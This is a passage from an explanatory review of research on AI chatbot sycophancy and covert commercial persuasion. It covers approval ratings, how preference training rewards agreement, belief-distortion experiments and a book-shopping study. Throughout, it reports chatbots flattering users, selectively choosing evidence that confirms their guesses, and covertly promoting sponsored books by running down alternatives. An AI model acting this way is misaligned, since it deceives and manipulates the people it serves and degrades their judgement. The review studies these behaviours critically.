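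The reason people disliked the objective persona is less clear. It had instructions to be respectful, but also to "push back directly" and skip unnecessary praise, so it differed from the baseline in manner as well as in how often it agreed. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate these causes. A chatbot that corrected people just as often but more warmly might have lost less approval, or none.

The accuracy scores and the ratings also come from different tasks. The discussion topics had no correct answers, so participants never saw the objective persona answer correctly where another would have been wrong. The study therefore doesn't show that people prefer inaccurate answers, but it does show that trust can be a poor guide to reliability. Participants trusted the baseline and hard-sycophantic personas about equally, although one withstood pressure far better than the other.

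*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, an experiment registered for May 2026, would test more directly whether users prefer chatbots that agree with them. Participants give a chatbot's answers up to five stars, and the researchers compare ratings by whether each answer is correct and whether it agrees with the participant.

Naveed and Fain also tested whether the personas differed in usefulness. They asked another 198 people to write two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and to revise them using a persona's feedback. People who used the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who used the soft-sycophantic one. All four groups' emails improved, but their final quality scores, given by another language model, did not differ significantly. Candid feedback might have mattered more in a harder task.

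*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) also suggests that a chatbot loses more trust by opposing users' opinions than it gains by agreeing with them. Participants' average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced their opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. They tended to praise the opposing chatbot for good reasoning and logical arguments, but trusted it significantly less than either of the others.

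When people want personal advice, though, they do seem to like agreement for its own sake. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Users of the sycophantic one rated it higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for making them feel valued (by 0.73), but not for practical information. In the paper's three-way choice test, 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic chatbot over the neutral and challenging ones. They were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

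The difference in subject may explain why a neutral chatbot did well in one set of experiments and less well in the other. A balanced account can satisfy someone discussing plastic bans, but someone describing a painful row with a friend may also want sympathy. The studies also asked different questions. A person can reasonably enjoy talking to a chatbot that takes their side and still put more trust in one that doesn't, so a choice between chatbots doesn't show whether the person chose for enjoyment or trust.

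### Agreement with and without compliments

The effect of agreement also depends on how a chatbot expresses it. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang asked 224 people in the United States to discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Every version of the chatbot opened with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Half then argued only for the participant's side, while the others kept giving arguments for and against. Within each group, half also paid compliments such as "That's an excellent point!" and the rest kept to a formal, neutral tone.

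Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

| Tone | Chatbot adopted the participant's view | Chatbot stayed balanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral chatbot seem more authentic. People who found a chatbot authentic also tended to trust it and to say they would use it again. Sun and Wang conclude that a chatbot loses trust when it combines compliments with agreement and gains trust when it agrees in a neutral tone. They suggest that people take a single pleasing signal as sincere but suspect a motive when a chatbot gives several at once.

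The conclusion is plausible but rests on modest evidence. The combined effect of tone and agreement was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the differences in the table are small compared with their margins of error. The link to trust comes from a statistical model that assumes perceived authenticity affects trust. Participants rated both after the same chat, so trusting a chatbot could also have made it seem more sincere. They also rated the two tones as almost equally complimentary, at 4.97 and 4.81 on a seven-point scale.

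Both behaviours also had advantages when considered separately. Participants felt less irritated and found less to criticise when the chatbot adopted their view, and compliments made it seem more like a social being. Sun and Wang's model linked each of these reactions to greater trust. A flattering chatbot may therefore gain trust through warmth but lose some by seeming fake, and the net effect could depend on how obvious the flattery is.

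One result from Cheng and colleagues supports this. In the experiment that varied style, some participants read replies in the casual, personal tone of a close friend, and others read machine-like replies. The friendly tone reduced the effect of sycophancy on moral trust by 0.57 points. If the 0.61-point gain in the earlier table applies to the machine-like replies, as the analysis suggests, sycophancy barely raised moral trust when the tone was friendly. The estimate is imprecise, and tone made no significant difference to the other kind of trust. It also did not change how far the sycophantic replies shifted people's views of the conflict.

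Friendliness alone may do little to increase trust. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, about 50 people chatted with a friend-like AI system for five days and, for comparison, kept a journal. The conversations made them see AI as more capable of empathy, but their trust in chatbots was about the same after the chats (3.30) as after the journal (3.25).

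Outside experiments, friendliness and agreement often occur together. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) describes research in which models trained to be warmer became more sycophantic. Their error rates also rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as giving medical advice. Users might be suspicious of such a chatbot if it gushes. Sun and Wang's results suggest that removing the compliments but keeping the agreement could lead people to trust the chatbot more, even though they would have no more reason to trust it.

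### From one conversation to three weeks

Almost all of these ratings come from people who had just finished a short conversation. Because participants were randomly assigned, the ratings are good evidence of what caused their first impressions. But participants had no time to find out whether the advice was good, and people who say they would use a chatbot again may not do so. The novelty of a flattering chatbot could also wear off.

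The longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 people. Participants either discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood than those with the neutral one. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice.

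Participants felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Other reactions stayed level or declined slightly. The appeal of agreement therefore lasts beyond a first conversation, at least for personal advice. Because the researchers set the schedule, the experiment can't show how often people would have returned by choice.

Ratings given right after each conversation also couldn't measure a possible downside that appeared by the end of the study. People who had used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The researchers suggest that friends and family compared less well with a chatbot that was so easy to talk to.

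### Ratings in real conversations with Claude

Users of commercial chatbots often rate them by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed such ratings for Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. They were looking for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the exchange could lead to one of three outcomes:

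- The user could come to hold false beliefs about the world, for example because Claude confirms a theory that somebody is persecuting them.
- The user could adopt a value judgement that isn't really their own, for example by letting Claude decide whether a partner is "toxic".
- The user could act against their own values, for example by sending a romantic message that Claude wrote word for word.

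Severe cases were rare. The most common, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in a sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. To study approval, the researchers used an AI system to classify a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three outcomes had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

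In conversations that showed signs of actual harm, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs. These users often expressed regret. Some who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But approval stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Someone who now believes in a conspiracy doesn't realize that anything went wrong and thinks Claude has helped them see the truth.

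This contrast is probably the most useful evidence about what ratings can show. Ratings can reflect harm that users have recognised by the time they rate, but not harm that comes later. A successful deception may even improve ratings.

The study has limits as evidence about sycophancy in particular. Many of the conversations involved validation and flattery, but in others, users wanted a decision or a finished message and were pleased to get one. Users chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. There is no record of how the same person would have rated a more challenging reply. Sharma and colleagues add that their AI classifiers made mistakes. In the larger sample, they found no evidence that users had actually adopted value judgements that weren't their own, so the low approval for that group deserves less weight.

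### How approval becomes a training signal

Developers train chatbots on people's ratings, so these preferences can shape how chatbots behave in later conversations. Wen and colleagues looked at how such training can reward convincing wrong answers, and agreeing with users is another way to get high ratings. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as a possible result of taking helpfulness too far, because a chatbot appears more helpful when it assumes the user is right.

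Training can turn even a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. Suppose that people compare pairs of replies that are identical except that one agrees with the user, and they choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time. A preference model trained on such choices gives each reply a score. A common formula for relating scores to choices is:

probability of preferring reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

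A 55% probability that raters prefer the agreeable reply corresponds to a score about 0.2 higher for that reply. The difference is small, but it always favours agreement. If a chatbot then writes eight replies, each with a 50% chance of agreeing, and delivers the one with the highest score, it will agree unless all eight disagree. The chance of agreement is therefore 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, even though the raters were almost evenly divided.

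Real training is less extreme because replies also differ in accuracy, clarity and other qualities that affect the score. A correct reply can still score higher than a sycophantic one if raters recognise that it is correct and value correctness enough. Sycophantic replies are most likely to score higher when raters can't tell which reply is correct, or when the question has no correct answer, as with many quarrels.

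In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. According to Sun and Wang, the company found that the chatbot had become "overly flattering or agreeable" and acknowledged that optimising for short-term user satisfaction had produced "overly supportive but disingenuous responses". OpenAI's explanation matches the mechanism described above.

The episode also shows that users can like individual replies but dislike the overall result. The update drew a public backlash even though it had been trained to satisfy users. People may welcome a compliment in one reply but tire of compliments in every reply, or they may object once the flattery is obviously insincere. The experiments in which added sycophancy did not increase approval are consistent with this.

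Withdrawing the update did not remove the milder sycophancy that people seem to accept. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the replies that sided with people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update. A company that waits for complaints would probably catch extreme sycophancy but miss the milder kind.

Developers don't have to rely on users' thumbs-up ratings, however. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more replies did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. The thumbs-up data had suggested that users strongly like such replies. The preference model did not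 strongly favour them, but it did not reliably reject them either.

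## Whether agreement from a chatbot distorts judgement

People can enjoy a chatbot's agreement without being influenced by it. Experiments on whether agreement changes what people believe or decide have had conflicting results. In a number puzzle, an ordinary chatbot made people more confident in wrong answers. In a larger experiment with 30 kinds of decision, an ordinary chatbot mostly argued for what users already wanted to do, but on average it moved them away from that choice.

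### How true examples can mislead a rational user

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that a chatbot's agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly and doesn't want flattery. The chatbot can do this without saying anything false, by choosing examples that fit what the user already thinks.

Their argument starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence:

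p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Here h is a hypothesis, d₀ is the evidence the user began with, and d₁ is a new example from the chatbot. p(h | d₀) is how probable the user thought the hypothesis was before seeing the example, and p(d₁ | h) is how likely the example would be if the hypothesis were true. The updated belief, p(h | d₀, d₁), is proportional to (∝) the product of these two terms, so the user calculates the product for every hypothesis and then scales the results to add up to 1.

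The user tells the chatbot their current guess, which Batista and Griffiths call h*. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and draws its example, d₁, from the real process, p(d | true process). With enough such examples, the user will settle on the truth if it is among the hypotheses they are considering. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws from p(d | h*), the examples expected if the guess were right. The user doesn't know this and treats the example as independent evidence.

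Suppose a user sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. The true rule is "any three even numbers", but the user guesses "even numbers that go up by two". For simplicity, assume that the numbers stop at 20 and that the user thinks the two rules are equally likely. The true rule allows 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sequences, while the guess allows eight, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20.

The chatbot now offers 8-10-12. If it were picking at random, this sequence would have a 1 in 8 chance under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the true one. The example seems to favour the narrow rule by 125 to 1, so the user's confidence in it rises from 50% to 99.2%. An unbiased chatbot would have picked from all 1,000 sequences, 992 of which, such as 14-4-20, would have disproved the narrow rule.

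The user's arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot wasn't picking sequences at random. A user who knew that it always picked one to fit the guess would expect a sequence like 8-10-12 under either rule, so seeing it would leave them at 50%.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that a whole population of such users makes no progress on average:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The average covers every guess a user might make, weighted by how probable users find it, and every example the chatbot might give in reply. In the number example, half the users would guess the narrow rule and become 99.2% sure of it. The other half would guess the true rule, and nearly all of them would see a sequence that disproves the narrow one. Average confidence in the narrow rule would still be exactly 50%, although almost everyone would have become much more certain of their first guess.

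### The number puzzle with a real chatbot

Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people online a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. The rule was that all three numbers must be even.

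| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a list of random even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| As it liked (the baseline chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the baseline chatbot. Most of them still failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so they had some idea that they hadn't solved the puzzle. Users of the baseline chatbot became slightly more confident, although 94% of them were wrong. A fifth chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and validating but was given no instructions about choosing sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Extra warmth therefore did no visible harm beyond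 that of the baseline chatbot.

The results for confidence support the theory better than those for discovery. Batista and Griffiths predicted that more people would find the rule when the chatbot contradicted their guesses than when it confirmed them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). One reason may be that a contradiction can suggest another wrong rule. For example, the sequence 2-8-14 disproves "goes up by two" but still goes up in equal steps. The random group also had more dropouts: 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If everyone who left had failed to find the rule, the random group's discovery rate would fall to about 25%, still far above the baseline.

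The baseline chatbot may not have been sycophantic. A sequence like 8-10-12 is an obvious continuation of 2-4-6, and a language model might produce it whatever the user had guessed. Batista and Griffiths mention this tendency towards consistency and training on human approval as possible causes, and the effect on the user is the same in both cases.

The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well. The typical guess is narrower than the true rule, so the chatbot can confirm it indefinitely without giving a false example. A truthful chatbot is less able to mislead users when hardly any real evidence supports their view.

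### Political conversations

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants briefly discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot that either validated or challenged their view, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs (Hedrih, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 2026).

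Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that in the first experiment the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes to gun control 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These changes are modest, though they came from a single brief conversation. GPT-4o with no added instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

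Participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, even though the researchers had instructed both kinds of chatbot which side to take. People who suspect bias only when a chatbot disagrees with them will accept slanted arguments for their own view. The sycophantic chatbots also inflated people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

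The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who used the agreeable one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who used the disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no such difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This fits Batista and Griffiths' account, in which the selection of evidence distorts judgement and compliments matter little. But some of the gap may exist because the disagreeable chatbot's opposing facts made people more moderate.

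Naveed and Fain found no sign that extra agreement from the chatbot entrenched participants' opinions in policy discussions. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the four chatbot personas. Opinions moved away from neutral in 26.4% of discussions with the hard-sycophantic persona, compared with 28.3% for the baseline and 19.0% for the objective persona.

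The objective persona seemed to lower people's confidence more often than the baseline did, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6%, but the overall difference between personas narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. On questions without correct answers, a fall in confidence isn't necessarily an improvement.

Ordinary chatbots can change political opinions without making people more or less partisan. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 44% of participants said talking with a language model had changed their views on US political issues. Organised discussions between citizens had brought the two parties' supporters closer together, but the researchers found no evidence that the conversations with language models did so.

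### Thirty decisions and a failed prediction

Conlon and Schwardmann tested decisions instead of opinions, and they included a group that made its decisions without any chatbot. They took 30 tasks from an earlier study so that they couldn't pick ones likely to produce a particular result. Among other things, participants divided money with a stranger, chose between a savings account and a stock market fund, estimated a tax bill and said what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Each of the 1,500 participants did ten tasks:

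1. They read about the decision and said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a little money or a lot.
2. They then had no conversation, a conversation with a baseline chatbot, or a conversation with a more sycophantic version. Conversations lasted up to four minutes, and the opening message told the chatbot which way they were leaning.
3. They made their final decision. In most tasks, real money depended on it.

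The baseline chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. If participants had taken these considerations at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

Without a chatbot, the two groups' final decisions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The baseline chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth, with each group moving about 0.1 towards the other. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, significantly or nearly so in ten of them. The coffee purchase was the only task in which it grew by a nearly significant amount.

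Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82.3% predicted that it would widen the gap between decisions. Only 10% expected the gap to shrink by as much as it did. The survey had just asked the experts about sycophancy, which may have made them more pessimistic.

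The more sycophantic chatbot, which raised considerations supporting the user's initial leaning 77% of the time, almost eliminated the effect, leaving its users' decisions about as far apart as those of people who had used no chatbot. Agreement therefore did push people towards their initial leanings, but even this stronger form only offset whatever was pulling them the other way.

Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot only 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task. These differences show a lack of demand for extra agreement, but no strong dislike of it. Companies don't seem to be making their models more sycophantic, either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found that every one favoured the user's leaning, but that models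 had not become more sycophantic since 2024.

The chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations in the tasks with a correct answer, which give the clearest evidence of whether it improved people's judgement. The other tasks offer no independent way to tell whether participants were wise to move away from their initial leaning. Participants became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but this does not show that they chose well, since people with the wrong rule in the number puzzle had also become more confident.

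### When users can correct for a slant

Conlon and Schwardmann's idea that users adjust for the sycophancy they expect could explain these results. Someone who expects a chatbot to take their side would give its agreement little weight, but could still learn from a fact or an objection. Frequent AI users moved further from their initial leanings than occasional users did, which fits this account, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

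The gap between decisions shrank more in conversations where the chatbot raised more objections and stated more facts. Flattery was most weakly correlated with this change. These are correlations, but they agree with Rathje and colleagues' finding that facts influence attitudes more than validation does.

This explains much of the conflict with the number puzzle results. In the puzzle, people's only new evidence was the chatbot's sequences, and those from the baseline chatbot gave them almost no information about the rule. Even users who corrected perfectly for the slant could have avoided false confidence but not found the rule. In the decision tasks, 38% of the considerations the chatbot raised went against the user, and it could also help with a calculation. The novices who repaired programs in Bo and colleagues' study were more like the puzzle users, because their sycophantic chatbot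 had instructions to withhold corrections.

But people don't always make the correction. Users of the baseline chatbot in the number puzzle became more confident when they should have learned almost nothing, and Rathje's participants thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased. People may recognise a one-sided argument more easily than a one-sided choice of examples, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

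Even perfect reasoners who know about sycophancy remain somewhat vulnerable to it. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations about a claim that was either true or false. In each round, the user stated an opinion and the chatbot replied with one of two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. When sycophantic, the chatbot reported whatever best supported the user's opinion, and in one version it could make the evidence up.

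The researchers counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half the conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic and free to invent evidence, and users assumed it was impartial. It happened far less often when users knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how much from its replies. When 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic, these users still became sure of the false answer more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy was easier to detect and they grew sceptical.

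Restricting the chatbot to true evidence helped unsuspecting users but did not fully protect them. For users who knew about sycophancy, a chatbot that selectively presented true evidence was more dangerous than one that made evidence up, probably because selection leaves fewer statistical traces.

A simulation can't show how often real people go wrong in this way. Chandra and colleagues chose the numbers somewhat arbitrarily, and their simulated users couldn't check anything with a friend or a search engine. But the simulation does show that a chatbot could help most people while making a few very confident in something false, a pattern that an average such as Conlon and Schwardmann's would not reveal. The Human Line Project has recorded almost 300 cases of people developing outlandish beliefs during long chatbot conversations. These reports don't establish how common the problem is or what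 caused each case, but they concern much longer exchanges than a four-minute conversation about a tax bill.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

How harmful a chatbot's agreement appears depends partly on the comparison group. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, people who used an agreeable chatbot ended up surer that they were right about a conflict than people who used a critical one. Some of that difference may have arisen because the criticism made people doubt themselves.

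*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment with 1,099 people that instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. The researchers used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were just as willing to consider the other person's perspective. The researchers measured slightly different things from Cheng and colleagues, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it gives reason to doubt that agreement alone caused all of it.

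The comparison group can't explain every harmful effect, because Rathje's sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme than a control conversation about pets did. Results on politics may also differ from those on the economic tasks because people care more about their existing political views. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that agreement could have stronger effects on decisions tied to a person's identity, which their tasks mostly did not involve.

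### Repeated agreement and other people

The same paper on human interaction suggests that repeated agreement affects how people see their relationships more than how sure they are of their opinions. The researchers first asked 228 people what they wanted when they sought advice. They wanted understanding and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI system, but wanted practical information about equally from both. Users' ratings in a separate experiment showed that a sycophantic chatbot is good at providing understanding and recognition.

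In another experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). Both effects are small, and the researchers measured expectations rather than real conversations.

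The three-week experiment tested whether such effects last. Participants generally felt better understood by other people than by their chatbot, by an average of 0.13 points with the sycophantic chatbot and 0.56 with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. A statistical analysis linked this to how close the chatbot came to other people in making them feel understood, rather than to how understanding it seemed on its own.

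Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot did not make people more certain of their views than three weeks with a neutral one. It also didn't reduce their intellectual humility or significantly increase their tendency to rate themselves above the average person, an increase Rathje and colleagues had found after brief political conversations. The three-week discussions covered personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the subject may account for some of the difference between the studies. Unlike the chatbot in this study, a commercial chatbot that remembers its users could also return to the same belief week after week.

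Agreement could still have led to worse decisions, even if it didn't make people more certain. The sycophantic chatbot gave advice that was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the neutral chatbot's, and its users were more inclined to follow the advice they received.

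## Hidden persuasion in shopping, personal advice and politics

Unlike sycophancy, which reinforces what people already think, covert steering pushes them towards what an operator or advertiser wants. In experiments on shopping and personal advice, covert steering changed many people's choices, and most of them didn't report noticing it. But when a chatbot covertly argued about a government policy during eight weeks of everyday use, it barely changed people's views.

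### Five ways to promote a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. (The researchers later had to pay them its price in cash instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.) A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", and participants shopped in one of five ways:

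- **Search with placement:** A conventional search page showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat with placement:** A chatbot showed its recommendations in a row that users could swipe through. It put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- **Chat with persuasion:** The chatbot looked the same but had instructions to persuade users to choose a sponsored book.
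- **Labelled persuasion:** The researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and these products carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** The chatbot had instructions to persuade users subtly and hide that it was doing so.

Each time a chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five books that best matched the request, one of which was randomly chosen to be sponsored. Someone picking blindly would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results didn't differ significantly between them.

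| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

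The paper's main comparison is between search, where 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, and chat with persuasion, where 61.2% did. These versions differ in both the interface and the sales pitch, but the interface seems to have mattered little, since participants using the placement-only chatbot did not choose sponsored books significantly more often than those using the search page. Adding persuasion to the same chatbot raised the rate by 34.4 percentage points, so roughly one participant in three chose a sponsored book because of the pitch.

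The label and warning lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. But the margin of error also includes a reduction of about 12 points, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless. The researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the other three, which makes comparisons between the two sets slightly less reliable.

### How many shoppers noticed

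After choosing a book, participants answered a direct question about whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the products they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those products that were actually sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored:

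0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179, or 17.9%

Participants who suspected bias could usually tell which book the chatbot was promoting. The score is low because only 22.3% of participants reported bias, even though the question had just raised the possibility. Since 61.2% chose a sponsored book, at least 38.9% chose one without reporting bias, though some of them would have chosen the same book anyway.

Some reports of bias were probably guesses. The placement-only chatbot's users had a detection score of 3.6%, and those who reported bias named the right products 37.6% of the time, so about 10% reported bias (3.6 ÷ 37.6). This chatbot put sponsored books first, but its descriptions were neutral, so 10% can serve as a rough false-alarm rate. Compared with that rate, persuasion increased reports of bias by only about 13 percentage points. If equal numbers of people had used each chatbot, guessing from these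 reports which one a person had used would have been right about 56% of the time, close to the 54% average for people detecting each other's lies.

Concealment reduced reports of bias to 14.6% and the detection score to 9.5%, but it also made the chatbot less persuasive. The concealing chatbot increased sponsored choices by about 14 points over the placement-only chatbot, compared with 34 for the persuasive one, so hiding the sales pitch reduced its effect by about 60%. A company that wanted to steer customers secretly would face the same trade-off, although it might accept fewer sales for a lower risk of complaints.

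### Running down the alternatives

In the transcripts, the persuasive chatbot used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books, and tailored its description to the user 65 points more often. It also made the other books less appealing, adding caveats or warnings to them 55 points more often and giving them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about one of the others.

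The concealing chatbot still added more caveats to unsponsored books, by 38 points, but the gap in perfunctory descriptions shrank to 8 points and the gap in length to 29 words. Salvi and colleagues estimate that differences in tactics account for more than half of the sales gap between the two chatbots.

Caveats about other books correlated most strongly with choosing sponsored books, followed by perfunctory descriptions. These correlations may not be causal, because the chatbot chose its tactics during each conversation. For example, a hesitant shopper may have prompted more caveats and also been easier to persuade.

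If neglecting the alternatives does drive sales, it is easier to understand why few shoppers detect the persuasion. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) defines commercial influence as the difference between what a chatbot produces when a sponsor intervenes and what it would have produced otherwise. Shoppers see only one of these outputs, so if a novel's description is dull, they can't tell whether the chatbot is underselling the book or the book is dull.

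Shoppers also had little to fact-check. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books, whereas in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, chatbots defending wrong quiz answers nearly always made a false statement. Participants in the book study were also asked not to look up the books elsewhere. Real shoppers could read independent reviews, which might expose a one-sided recommendation even if each sentence in it was true.

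### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

Participants then chose between keeping their book and receiving $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues argue that the persuasion genuinely convinced participants, because people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money more often.

This interpretation slightly overstates the result. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Many evidently didn't care much about their choice, whether or not a chatbot had promoted it. It may be easy to sway someone choosing among five suitable books who doesn't feel strongly about any of them. The result does suggest that people valued the promoted books about as much as the ones other participants had chosen with less interference.

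The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion groups. Only about a third had kept it at first, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. The drop was just as large among people who had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout. The researchers suggest that these participants had noticed the labels but hadn't connected them with the chatbot's arguments.

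### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

Shopping chatbots built on older models could already steer people covertly. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a GPT-4 assistant asked people about their preferences and then nudged them towards a particular product. This significantly influenced their choices in a simulated purchase. The researchers described this as a proof of concept.

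In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested advertising in chatbot conversations that were mostly not about shopping. They told 179 participants that the study was about a chatbot's personality and asked them to use the chatbot for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals and drafting a cover letter. One group used a chatbot without advertising. For the others, the system built a profile of each user from their messages and worked a relevant product into its replies. Some of these users also saw a small "Sponsored" link below any reply containing an advertisement. Within each group, some participants used GPT-4o and others used the older GPT-3.5.

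In the advertising groups, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that they were advertisements, even though products appeared almost eight times per conversation on average. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned the education company Coursera and the networking site LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Some participants with more chatbot experience recognised the advertising immediately, and one said it was "fairly obvious because most LLMs do not do that".

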